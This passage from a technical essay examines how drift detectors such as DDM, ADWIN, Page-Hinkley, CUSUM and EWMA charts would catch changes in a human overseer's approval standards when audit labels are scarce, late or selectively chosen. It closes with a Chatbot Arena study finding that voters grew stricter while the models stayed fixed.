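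Detectors that watch only the incoming cases have the opposite weakness and can miss changes in how people judge those cases. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) recommends monitoring the data's distribution instead of the model's errors, because errors are only loosely linked to drift. But if an overseer starts refusing actions they used to accept, the proposed actions look the same as before. In Oda's tests, a detector that saw only the inputs missed every SEA and STAGGER change.

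Oda's own monitor uses both the cases and their labels. It trains two classifiers to tell whether a case comes from an older or a more recent period. One sees only the case, which here would be the proposed action, and the other also sees the overseer's decision. If the decision makes the period easier to guess, the overseer is treating similar actions differently. The method rests on an identity from information theory:

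*I*(*Z*; *X*, *Y*) = *I*(*Z*; *X*) + *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*)

Here *Z* is the period, *X* the action and *Y* the decision, and *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right measures the change in the mix of actions. The second is zero if the overseer would still decide every action the same way. When the two periods have almost no similar actions, the monitor reports that the periods can't be compared.

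This monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, missed no changes and identified the type correctly each time. Those are good results, but Oda was testing a new method on streams he chose himself, and zero in 40 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%. The monitor is also slow for an overseer. At 20 labels a day, its delays of 500 to 1,650 labels would last 25 to 83 days.

### Why DDM looks cautious in another test

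Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle ran ten detectors on 16 datasets for *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. ADWIN found the largest share of the changes and was fast, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slower.

A preliminary test of ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM on a gradual change, using three different models, showed how much a detector's ranking depends on the model it monitors. The score was the average number of labels between false alarms divided by the average delay, then multiplied by the share of changes detected.

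| Model making the predictions | Labels between DDM's false alarms | DDM's delay | Changes DDM missed | DDM's rank of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 labels | 70% | first |
| Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 labels | 40% | last |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 23,130 | 358 labels | 80% | second |

DDM ranked first with naive Bayes but would be little use to an overseer, because it missed 70% of the changes. Its high score came from a long interval between false alarms, equivalent to 33 years of audits. ADWIN ranked last, although it missed only 40% of the changes. Its delay was 518 labels, and it raised a false alarm about every 16 months.

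For the main test, Iovine and colleagues replaced these models with Sliding Heatmap, in nine configurations. It divides the possible cases into a grid and predicts the most common label among recent cases in the same cell. The grid is empty at first, so the model often has to guess. Its error rate probably starts high and falls for some time, which protects DDM from false alarms. Oda's logistic model has less to learn, and its error rate probably levels off sooner. In this respect it is more like a frozen approval predictor.

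The two comparisons also count false alarms differently. Oda reports the share of runs with at least one false alarm. Iovine and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the total of false alarms and successful detections. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm in 65% of streams and finds all five changes in every stream. Its false-alarm rate is 65% by Oda's measure and 11.5% by theirs (0.65/5.65).

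The time allowed for detection also affects the results, especially for ADWIN, which can raise several alarms for one change. Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, ran ADWIN on a stream whose error rate rose from 1% to 4%. It raised alarms 607, 927, 959, 1,311, 1,343, 1,439 and 1,727 labels after the change. Iovine and colleagues ignore repeated alarms within a set window but count later ones as false. Under this rule, ADWIN would have no false alarms with a window of 2,000 labels, but four with a window of 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 80%.

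Different default settings may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Iovine and colleagues used CapyMOA's defaults, while Oda doesn't name a library. Defaults can differ widely between libraries, as they do for Page-Hinkley.

A third comparison supports the view that DDM is cautious. *OPTWIN* (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023) used the defaults in MOA, the software CapyMOA is built on. On simulated streams of 0s and 1s with sudden changes, DDM raised 0.2 false alarms per run, ADWIN 1.9 and EDDM 6.6. On AGRAWAL, a set of artificial classification problems, with a naive Bayes model and a change every 20,000 labels, DDM raised 0.9 false alarms per 100,000 labels, far fewer than in Oda's streams. Differences in counting can't explain all of that gap. But DDM was slower to detect changes, taking 1,876 labels on average compared with 229 for ADWIN.

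For a frozen approval predictor, the most relevant tests use a constant error probability and no learning model. Pears and colleagues ran such a test with 200,000 labels and a 10% error rate. ADWIN, with δ set to 0.1, raised about four false alarms, or one every six or seven years at 20 labels a day. Page-Hinkley, with a threshold of 10 and a slack of 0.02, raised 27, or about one a year.

### Changes added to real data

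Artificial streams tend to have simpler cases than real ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira and colleagues took seven real datasets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, and introduced a change at a random point. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, with 50 trials for each type of change.

In the type of drift most like a change in an overseer's standards, every case that would have had one particular label got a different one after the drift began. SEED and STEPD, two detectors that compare recent errors with older ones, did best.

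| Detector | Abrupt label changes detected | Gradual label changes detected | Correct alarms in the gradual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| DDM | 21% | 78% | 6% |
| Page-Hinkley | 7% | 5% | 5% |

DDM's 78% came with about 16 false alarms for every correct one. Even SEED and STEPD produced mostly false alarms in the gradual test. A detector that monitored only the inputs found 96% of abrupt changes to the order of the features but no label changes, which agrees with Oda's result.

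Cerqueira and colleagues concluded that the poor results of Page-Hinkley, and of a chart developed by Ross and colleagues, suggest fundamental limitations. The settings Cerqueira's team tried don't support that conclusion. For Page-Hinkley, they tried alarm thresholds of 30 or more and forgetting factors from 0.5 to 0.999. If the factor works as it does in datadriftR, a value of 0.9 removes a tenth of the score at every label. Each label adds less than 1, so the score stays below 10 and never reaches the threshold. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.5, so half of the factors they tried could never produce an alarm.

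Page-Hinkley could also do well in their experiments. On the electricity data with changed labels, it matched STEPD's F1 score of 0.78 when used with a learning method called OzaBoost, but it scored between 0 and 0.06 with the four other learning methods. F1 combines the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A chart designed to keep false alarms constant

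With a fixed alarm threshold, the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. When Pears and colleagues raised the constant error rate from 10% to 30%, Page-Hinkley's average interval between false alarms fell from about 7,400 labels to 1,050. Ross and colleagues designed their chart to avoid this. They also found that detector settings calibrated on one dataset may not work for another. With the same classifier, one competing method's settings gave an average run length of 600 on one artificial dataset but only 285 on a second.

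The chart is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which gives each label less weight as it gets older. If *x*ₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the average is

*Z*ₜ = (1 − *w*)*Z*ₜ₋₁ + *wx*ₜ

where *w* is the weight of the newest label. The chart compares *Z*ₜ with the plain average of all labels so far, *p̂*ₜ. After a short start-up period, it raises an alarm when

*Z*ₜ > *p̂*ₜ + *L* × sqrt(*p̂*ₜ(1 − *p̂*ₜ) × *w*/(2 − *w*))

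The square root is the standard deviation of *Z*ₜ when nothing has changed. The control limit *L* sets how many standard deviations an alarm requires. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find the *L* that gives a chosen average run length at each error rate, and fitted a formula to the results. The chart uses this formula to recalculate *L* as *p̂*ₜ changes.

They recommend a *w* of 0.2, which makes *Z*ₜ as noisy as an average of nine labels. At a 10% error rate, the standard deviation of *Z*ₜ is 10 percentage points, so the doubling in the running example would raise *Z*ₜ by only one standard deviation. A *w* of 0.2 suits their test streams, in which the correct labels reversed completely. An overseer would do better with a *w* of about 0.02, which is like averaging 99 labels and reduces the standard deviation to 3 points, but would need new simulations to set the limits because the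 published ones are only for 0.2.

One of the published formulas also appears to contain a misprint. A longer run length should require a higher limit, but at a 10% error rate the formulas give limits of 2.15 for a run length of 100, 3.36 for 400 and only 1.91 for 1,000. Pears and colleagues tested the chart with its run length set to 1,000, so 200,000 stationary labels should have produced about 200 false alarms.

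| Constant error rate | *L* from the published formula | False alarms found by Pears and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1,722 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2,728 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 550 |
| 50% | −1.9 | 16,372 |

They suggested that the simulations behind the formula might be more precise around 30%. The formula itself is a more likely cause, because the count is lowest where *L* is highest and enormous where *L* is negative. At a 10% error rate and with the published limit, two errors within four labels trigger an alarm, and an unchanged predictor makes such a pair about every 47 labels. Cerqueira and colleagues also left out 0.2 when they searched for the best *w*. These poor results are therefore weak evidence about how a correctly calibrated chart would perform.

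### Is drift detection a well-posed problem?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that better benchmarks can't solve the underlying problem, which is that a detector compares two groups of cases and its result depends on where it divides them. In their example, the average of a measurement climbs from 0 to about 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the record in the middle gives two halves whose averages differ by about 5, only about half the change from start to end. To choose the right split, one would already have to know how the data had changed.

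They add that researchers usually can't check an alarm on real data, because there is no record of the true changes. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove the alarm was right, since training on recent data often helps anyway.

Their experiments on 11 real data streams support this second point. On the electricity data, a naive Bayes model restarted every 60 labels was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% when DDM triggered the restarts and 82.3% when ADWIN did. Repeating the previous label was right 84.8% of the time. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, generally did better than single models with detectors, even when the forests were only retrained at intervals on all the data so far.

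Regular restarts did worse than the detectors DDM and ADWIN on INSECTS-Abrupt, a dataset with documented sudden changes. Naive Bayes was right 54.2% of the time with regular restarts, 61.2% with DDM and 63.2% with ADWIN. So detectors can help when the data contain distinct changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that their results don't make drift detection pointless.

The definition of drift doesn't depend on a split. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) proves that drift is present exactly when the data and time are statistically dependent, so that knowing when a case arrived gives you information about the case. Choosing a split is therefore an estimation problem. A poor choice can hide a change or blur its timing, but it is still meaningful to ask whether drift is present.

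For an approval predictor, an overseer can also ask only whether the frozen model is wrong more often than it was when it went into use. To check an alarm, the overseer can audit 200 fresh cases. This would estimate the error rate with a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points, small enough to tell a 20% error rate from 10%. Retraining at regular intervals might keep the predictor accurate, but the overseer wouldn't learn from it that the standards had changed, which they may want to know for its own sake.

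The most useful part of the criticism is that an alarm shows when something changed but not where. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) argues that adapting a model requires identifying which kinds of cases have changed. Suppose messages to outside contractors make up 12% of audited actions, and an overseer who always approved them starts refusing them all. If the predictor was wrong on 10% of these messages, it is now wrong on 90%. Its overall error rate rises from 10% to 19.6%, almost exactly as in the running example.

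The paper CUSUM takes about five days to detect this change in the combined error stream. A separate record for contractor messages would gain only 2.4 labels a day, but three errors in a row would trigger an alarm. After the change, that would take fewer than four labels on average, or about a day and a half. The same rule would raise a false alarm about every 15 months on one record, or about every two months across eight records, one for each kind of action.

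### From artificial streams to a real overseer

Artificial streams can reveal faulty software and badly chosen thresholds, and show how delay depends on the size of a change. Their results are harder to apply to a person, partly because the streams are so long. In Oda's streams, the changes come after the equivalent of 500 days of audits, a history long enough to favour ADWIN over DDM. Pears and colleagues used 200,000 labels, which would take an overseer 27 years to supply.

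A simulated model with a constant error rate also makes its errors independently, whereas a real overseer's inconsistency can make a model's errors cluster. Cerqueira and colleagues used real cases but shuffled them, which removed any clustering. All these tests may therefore underestimate how often a detector would raise false alarms about a real person.

A benchmark also cannot show how often a particular overseer's standards change, and how far to trust an alarm depends on that rate. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm every eight months and never misses a change. If the overseer's standards change once every two years, three out of four alarms will be false.

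An overseer can get more relevant figures by applying an adapted version of Cerqueira and colleagues' method to real audit records, kept in their original order. For example, the overseer could take six months of decisions, reverse every approval of a contractor message after a randomly chosen day, and measure how long each detector takes to respond. Repeating this with different days and kinds of action would give a range of delays that reflects the overseer's inconsistency and the agent's actual mix of work.

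## Few, late and selected labels

The delays calculated so far are measured in audited labels. In practice, the number of days before the alarm and the number of wrong predictions that take effect in the meantime matter more. Suppose the approval predictor decides 1,000 cases a day. Once its error rate reaches 20%, it makes 200 mistakes a day until someone notices. The table converts the delays from the running example into days at three audit rates. The last column gives the number of mistakes made before the alarm at 20 audits a day.

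| Detector | Delay in labels | 5 audits a day | 20 audits a day | 100 audits a day | Wrong predictions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM kept on paper | 95 | 19 days | 4.8 days | 1 day | 950 |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 15 | 172 | 34 days | 8.6 days | 1.7 days | 1,720 |
| EDDM | 186 | 37 days | 9.3 days | 1.9 days | 1,860 |
| DDM | 239 | 48 days | 12 days | 2.4 days | 2,390 |
| ADWIN, normal approximation | 449 | 90 days | 22 days | 4.5 days | 4,490 |
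| Page-Hinkley, λ = 50 | 709 | 142 days | 35 days | 7.1 days | 7,090 |
| ADWIN, Hoeffding | 4,206 | 841 days | 210 days | 42 days | 42,060 |

Half of these mistakes would have happened anyway at the old error rate of 10%. There would be four times as many mistakes with 5 audits a day, and a fifth as many with 100. The table doesn't rank the detectors fairly, because they raise false alarms at very different rates.

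### When extra audits help less than expected

The table assumes 1,000 quiet labels before the change at every audit rate. Those take 200 days to collect at 5 a day and only 10 days at 100 a day. If the overseer's standards change on day 50 in every case, the quiet record holds 250, 1,000 or 5,000 labels, and the delays look different:

| Detector | 5 audits a day | 20 audits a day | 100 audits a day |
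|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM kept on paper | 19 days | 4.8 days | 1 day |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 15 | 45 days | 8.6 days | 1.6 days |
| EDDM | 17 days | 9.3 days | 9.3 days |
| DDM | 33 days | 12 days | 4.7 days |
| ADWIN, normal approximation | no alarm | 22 days | 3 days |
| Page-Hinkley, λ = 50 | 22 months | 35 days | 5.6 days |

Going from 20 to 100 audits a day doesn't make EDDM detect drift any sooner. Its delay in labels is proportional to the length of the quiet record, so with five times as many audits it needs five times as many labels. DDM's delay in labels grows with the square root of the record's length, so its delay in days falls, but by less than a factor of five. The CUSUM compares each label with a normal error rate fixed in advance, so its delay in days falls to a fifth.

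ADWIN and Page-Hinkley (λ = 50) degrade most at 5 audits a day, because 250 labels are at best barely enough to establish the normal level of error.

### Fewer labels also mean fewer false alarms

A detector's average run length is measured in labels, so false alarms come less often when fewer predictions are audited each day. The paper CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 4,800 labels, which is every seven weeks at 100 audits a day, every eight months at 20, and every two years and seven months at 5.

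An overseer with few labels can therefore use a lower stopping score. At 5 audits a day, one false alarm every eight months corresponds to an average run length of only 1,200 labels. Lowering the CUSUM's stopping score from 44 to about 32 achieves this and cuts the delay from 95 labels to about 65, or from 19 days to 13. At 100 audits a day, the same rate of one false alarm every eight months requires a stopping score of about 58, and the delay is about 130 labels, or 1.3 days.

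Lowering the threshold recovers some of the lost speed, but lowering it further brings back the false alarms. Of the rules considered so far, only the crude one of 4 errors in a block of 20 labels would respond within about a week at 5 audits a day. It would also raise a false alarm every 150 labels, or once a month.

### Blind periods after a reset

When labels are scarce, a detector also takes longer to start working. At 5 audits a day, it takes six days to reach DDM's minimum of 30 labels. Reaching EDDM's minimum of 30 errors takes about 60 days if the predictor is wrong 10% of the time.

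Because the wait begins again after every alarm, a single false alarm from EDDM would leave this overseer without monitoring for two months.

An overseer who has checked an alarm and found nothing wrong can avoid the wait to rebuild the detector's record by restoring the old record instead of clearing it. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids this wait because it restarts from a score of zero and keeps the same normal error rate for comparison. But measuring that rate beforehand is also slow, since collecting 1,000 labels at 5 a day takes 200 days.

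### Late labels

In finance, labels often arrive long after the prediction, although the usual assumption is that they arrive immediately, as *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) points out. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical waits of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. An overseer can usually answer within hours or days, but may let audits pile up.

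If every label arrives a fixed time late, the detector receives the same sequence later, so the lag adds directly to the detection delay. A one-week lag would raise the paper CUSUM's delay from 4.8 to 11.8 days and Page-Hinkley's from 35 to 42. Late labels therefore remove much of a fast detector's relative advantage.

Oda measured this effect on his own monitor. It detected changes in the correct answers after 1,300 samples with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. The delays did not affect its detection of changes in the mix of cases, because that part of the monitor uses no labels.

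Unlike a loan default, which doesn't depend on when the bank checks for it, an overseer's decision depends on the standards they hold when they make it. If those standards change on Wednesday and the overseer reviews Monday's proposals on Friday, the decisions already reflect the new standards. The time between a decision and its entry in the record delays the alarm, as does any pause in deciding. The record should be ordered by the date of the decision, because ordering it by the date of the proposal would place the change too early.

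Uneven lags are harder to handle than fixed ones. If the overseer answers routine cases the same day but puts off difficult ones for a week, the newest part of the record contains mostly routine cases, on which the predictor rarely errs. A change that affects difficult cases then takes longer to appear. Waiting until all of a day's audits are complete before entering any of them removes this distortion but adds a fixed lag.

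Labels that arrive in batches are easier to handle. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to also work when labels arrive late and in groups. Entering labels once a week delays an alarm by three or four days on average.

Late labels also matter after the predictor has been replaced. With 20 audits a day and a lag of one week, about 140 decisions on the old predictor's cases arrive after the switch. Counting the old predictor's errors against the new one could set off a false alarm. A better use is to run the new predictor on the same actions and compare its answers with the overseer's, as long as it wasn't trained on those labels.

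In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), late labels slowed recovery more than detection. The experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of medical images, and a controller that falls back to safer operation when it detects signs of drift. Delaying labels by 100 steps increased detection time from 20 steps to 21 and recovery time from 54 to 78. Recovery took longer because the controller needed labels to confirm that it was safe to resume normal operation. An approval predictor would also have to wait for labels after retraining.

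### Asking only when the model is unsure

The most widely used strategy for choosing a classifier's training examples, according to *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023), is to request labels for cases close to the boundary between its two answers. This can work well for training, but spending scarce audits on these difficult cases makes the error stream misleading.

Suppose the predictor is unsure about 200 of its 1,000 daily cases and confident about the other 800. The overseer then starts refusing a kind of action that the predictor confidently approves.

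| Cases | Number a day | Wrong before the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor unsure | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Predictor confident | 800 | 40 (5%) | 140 (17.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |

If the overseer sees only the unsure cases, the measured error rate is 30% both before and after the change. No detector can find the change in that record, however many labels it receives. The prototype at Nuro, which sent only sensitive actions to a person, would produce a similar record.

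A change in the rule for choosing which cases to label can also look like a change in the overseer's judgments. If the overseer switches from labeling random cases to labeling ones the model is unsure about, the measured error rate might jump from 10% to 30%, and detectors would soon raise an alarm.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that asking for labels on uncertain cases makes deterioration easier to detect, because models often perform worst on them. This is plausible when a model encounters unfamiliar cases, but much less so when a person changes their mind. The predictor learned its confidence from the person's earlier decisions, so it will remain just as confident about actions that the person now refuses.

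Some rules for choosing which cases to label partly address this. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes one by Žliobaitė and colleagues that multiplies the uncertainty threshold by a random number, so it occasionally requests labels for cases far from the decision boundary. The overseer then has some chance of seeing the model's confident mistakes, but the raw error rate still depends on which cases the rule selects.

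### Random audits and weighting

The simplest remedy is to choose audits at random. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends setting aside a separately drawn, representative sample and counting it in the labelling budget. An overseer could give the detector only the labels from random audits and use any extra labels on difficult cases for retraining.

If the overseer needs to combine both kinds of label in one estimate, inverse-probability weighting can correct for the selection. It counts each audited error as 1/*q* errors, where *q* is the probability that the case would be chosen for an audit. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) is an early paper that uses such weights to correct for how a learning program picks its examples.

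Suppose the overseer audits 18 of the 200 unsure cases and 2 of the 800 confident ones each day. An unsure case then has a 9% chance of being audited and a confident case 0.25%, so each error found counts as about 11 errors if the case was unsure and 400 if it was confident. Before the change, the daily audits find on average 5.4 errors among the unsure cases and 0.1 among the confident ones. The weighted total averages 60 + 40 = 100 errors in 1,000 cases, which matches the true error rate of 10%.

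The corrected estimate is right only on average. On most days the two audits of confident predictions find no error, but each error they do find raises that day's estimate by 40 percentage points. The standard error of the daily estimate is 12.5 points, compared with 6.7 for 20 random audits. Under this rule, the overseer would need about 70 labels a day to match the precision of 20 random ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also warns that weighting removes the bias but adds variance.

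A better choice of probabilities can reduce the variance instead, as *Active Testing* (2021) emphasises. In the example, the best split before the change is to audit about 7 unsure cases and 13 confident ones. This reduces the standard error to 5.9 points, which would take about 25 random audits to match. Unsure cases get a larger share of the audits than under random selection, but confident cases still get more audits because there are so many of them.

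In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) combines weighting with dividing the cases into groups. He proves that under mild conditions combining them is more accurate than using either technique alone, though badly chosen probabilities can limit the gain. In the experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), estimates from selected labels were biased without weighting and had about zero bias with it.

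DDM and EDDM can't use weighted errors directly, because their formulas assume that each entry is 0 or 1. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) puts the weights into an e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked after every label without inflating the false-alarm probability. The method requires every case to have a minimum probability of being chosen, because no weight could make up for mistakes that the overseer has no chance of seeing.

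### Asking more often when something looks wrong

An overseer can also vary the number of audits over time. Suppose the paper CUSUM runs at 20 audits a day, and the overseer switches to 100 a day whenever the score reaches 22, half its threshold, until the score returns to zero or raises an alarm. By a rough calculation, this shortens the delay in the running example from just under five days to a little over two and a half. While nothing has changed, the score reaches 22 about every 16 days and the extra audits last less than a day, so the average workload rises only from 20 audits a day to about 24. The extra audits don't distort the error rate as long as those cases are also chosen at random.

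Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, calculated how far this idea could go. He limits how many labels a monitor requests while the model is safe, but lets it request any number after a harmful change. If only the correct answers change, the worst-case delay in cases is at least approximately

ln(*A*)/*D* + 1/*b*

where *A* sets how rare false alarms must be, *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and the acceptable error rate, and *b* is the share of cases labelled in normal times. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence if every case has a label. The second is the wait for the next label, since a change can occur just after an audit.

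The bound is roughly 280 + 50 = 330 cases, or a third of a day, for a move from 10% to 20% with 20 audits per 1,000 cases and about one false alarm in eight months. The paper CUSUM with steady audits takes about 4,750 cases. No overseer would want to answer hundreds of requests within hours every time the score rose, and Cao leaves open whether any method reaches the bound. But the bound shows that much of the delay comes from auditing at a constant rate.

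Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, increase labelling after an alarm to help the model recover. Their rule quadruples the usual labelling rate for a while, then drops it to half the usual rate until the total is back on budget. An overseer who usually does 20 audits a day, for example, could do 80 a day for one week and 10 a day for the next six. The rule improved accuracy without increasing the total number of labels.

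In the same study, ADWIN detected drift well on one artificial dataset only when more than 25% of cases had labels and the labels were less than 200 samples late. An overseer who audits 2% of cases may still be able to use ADWIN, because the number of labels matters rather than the percentage, and an overseer's record keeps growing. The study's stream had 4,000 cases and changed halfway through, so a 5% budget supplied only about 100 labels before the change and 100 after it.

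### Choosing which kinds of action to audit

If a change affects only one kind of action, audits of the others are partly wasted. *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (Yi and Yang, 2025) studies two production lines that share a fixed number of tests. After each test, the method usually gives the line that looks more likely to have changed a 75% chance of being tested next. The other line gets a 25% chance, in case that assessment is wrong.

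When one line's failure rate rose from 10% to 20%, 100 adaptive tests detected the change 31% of the time, compared with 19% for equal allocation. Part of this advantage comes from the adaptive method's higher false-alarm rate, which was 0.24% per line, compared with 0.10% for equal allocation. At the adaptive method's false-alarm rate, equal allocation would detect about 25% of the changes, so roughly half of the advantage remains. With 40 tests, the published figures are 9% for the adaptive method and 10% for equal allocation, but the 10% appears to be a misprint, because the binomial distribution gives about 3%.

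Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, divide the labeling budget more explicitly between regions where the model has recently made large errors and regions that nobody has checked for a long time. They developed the method for models that predict numbers, such as electricity prices, but the division would also suit an approval predictor. An overseer could use 15 audits a day on kinds of action with recent errors and 5 on the kinds audited least recently. The overseer would again need to weight the overall error rate or keep a separate record for each kind of action.

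### Getting more from each label

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements real labels with synthetic ones from a second model. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

share of unaudited cases that the second model marks as wrong + (share of audited cases that the overseer marks as wrong − share of audited cases that the second model marks as wrong)

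Suppose a language model marks 12% of the unaudited predictions as wrong. Among 20 audited cases, it marks 2 as wrong and the overseer marks 4. The estimated error rate is 12% + (20% − 10%) = 22%. The correction in brackets makes the estimate right on average even if the language model is poor at spotting errors.

The experiments used one real label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using real labels alone, and a monitor without labels never raised one. In a test where a language model began to receive harder questions, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the method and 530 with real labels alone. The method shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A more accurate second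 model helped more, but one whose judgments barely match the real errors can slow the alarm, because the combined estimate can vary over a wider range and needs a larger safety margin.

In both tests, the incoming cases became harder, a change that a second model can partly detect. If only the overseer changes, a second model based on the old standards keeps marking the same cases as wrong. Even if it had identified all of the predictor's old errors, it would miss all the new ones once the error rate doubled to 20%, and its marks could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about 44%. That reduction would still be useful, but few models could predict the old errors so well.

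*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from each real label by using an index equal to 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. If the predictor gives an action a 95% chance of approval, the index is 0.05 if the overseer approves and 0.95 if the overseer refuses. The index can reveal a change while the error rate stays constant, for example when the predictor's correct answers become less confident.

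The index cannot replace audits because it requires the overseer's decision. It can also change simply because the agent moves to work that the predictor is less confident about. Lu and colleagues compare the index across every possible split of the recent record and raise an alarm if any comparison gives a small enough p-value. Their threshold limits false alarms in each comparison but not over the whole record. The evidence for their detector is mostly the accuracy of models retrained after its alarms, which is a weak test of detection.

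### Why signals without labels can miss a change in the person

Many monitoring systems use no labels and instead track the incoming cases, the model's answers or its confidence. Oda's tests showed that a detector limited to the incoming cases misses changes in the correct answers. Tracking the model's answers or confidence misses them too, because a frozen model's answers and confidence depend only on the incoming cases.

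Solozobov confirmed this on records of 1.37 million loans. When he changed the correct labels but not the applications, none of his four label-free measures changed. That is expected, because the measures don't use the labels, but it is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a dashboard of such measures.

Cao tested a monitor that uses changes in the inputs to decide when to request labels. He trained a model on Californian survey data to predict people's travel time, then altered its errors without altering the inputs. With labels for 0.2% of cases in normal times, this monitor missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. A monitor that requested labels based on its own record of errors missed it in only 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two missed it in 49.

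The input-triggered monitor can also generate many unnecessary label requests. When Cao moved his income model from California to Washington, DC, its error rate fell, but the unfamiliar inputs triggered requests for more than 99% of labels. An overseer whose agent started a new project could face nearly 1,000 requests a day. Any such trigger therefore needs a daily cap, as well as regular random audits to catch the changes it can't detect.

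Some signals carry information about the person without a formal audit. An overseer who has become stricter may undo more of the agent's actions or complain more often. These reactions are in effect unsolicited labels, but they are also selected, because people mostly react to mistakes they notice. A sudden increase in these reactions is a good reason to audit more cases, but the absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

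## Chatbot Arena: human standards that rose while the models stayed fixed

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people's standards for chatbots rose slowly and steadily, whereas the running example assumes that an overseer's standards change on a single day. The study analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became increasingly likely to reject both answers, even though the models had not changed.

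### The same pairs of models, judged again and again

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it. Chen and colleagues used only votes on pairs of fixed models, meaning either dated releases that the vendor presents as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with published weights. They excluded 23 names, such as claude-1, that could later point to a newer model.

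They then compared each pair of models only with itself at other times, because better models kept joining the site and a plain average would have mixed their progress with any change in the voters. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%.

Most pairs were on the site only briefly, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so this trend combines many short, overlapping records. A simpler check uses the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose about 1.5 points a month. Among pairs judged over at least six months, the rise was slower,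 at 1.10 points a month.

The site's overall rejection rate barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because better models offset the harsher voting. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports that "both are bad" votes between the top 25 models later dropped from roughly 17–20% to about 9% as models that reason before answering arrived. Gostev did not hold the models fixed, so his figures can't show whether standards were still rising. An overseer's approval rate is ambiguous in the same way, since it could stay at 90% for a year while the agent improves and the overseer becomes stricter.

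### Prompts, models and the website

Chen and colleagues tested whether something other than the voters could explain the rise.

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 points |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Models run with different settings | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
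| Changes to the voting page | Compare votes only within periods between the 11 major changes | 2.61 points |
| Changes to the voting page | Compare votes only within periods between all 56 changes | 1.03 points |

The evidence on prompts is the least complete. The voting records contain no text, and the measured features of prompts and conversations together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. People may have asked harder questions in ways that the tags missed. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features could account for the whole trend only if they explained about twelve times as much as the measured ones, assuming both kinds were equally related to time. Comparing identical prompts would be a better test. The closest available comparison uses prompts that recur often and gives a rise of 1.61 points, but with a standard error of 0.96.

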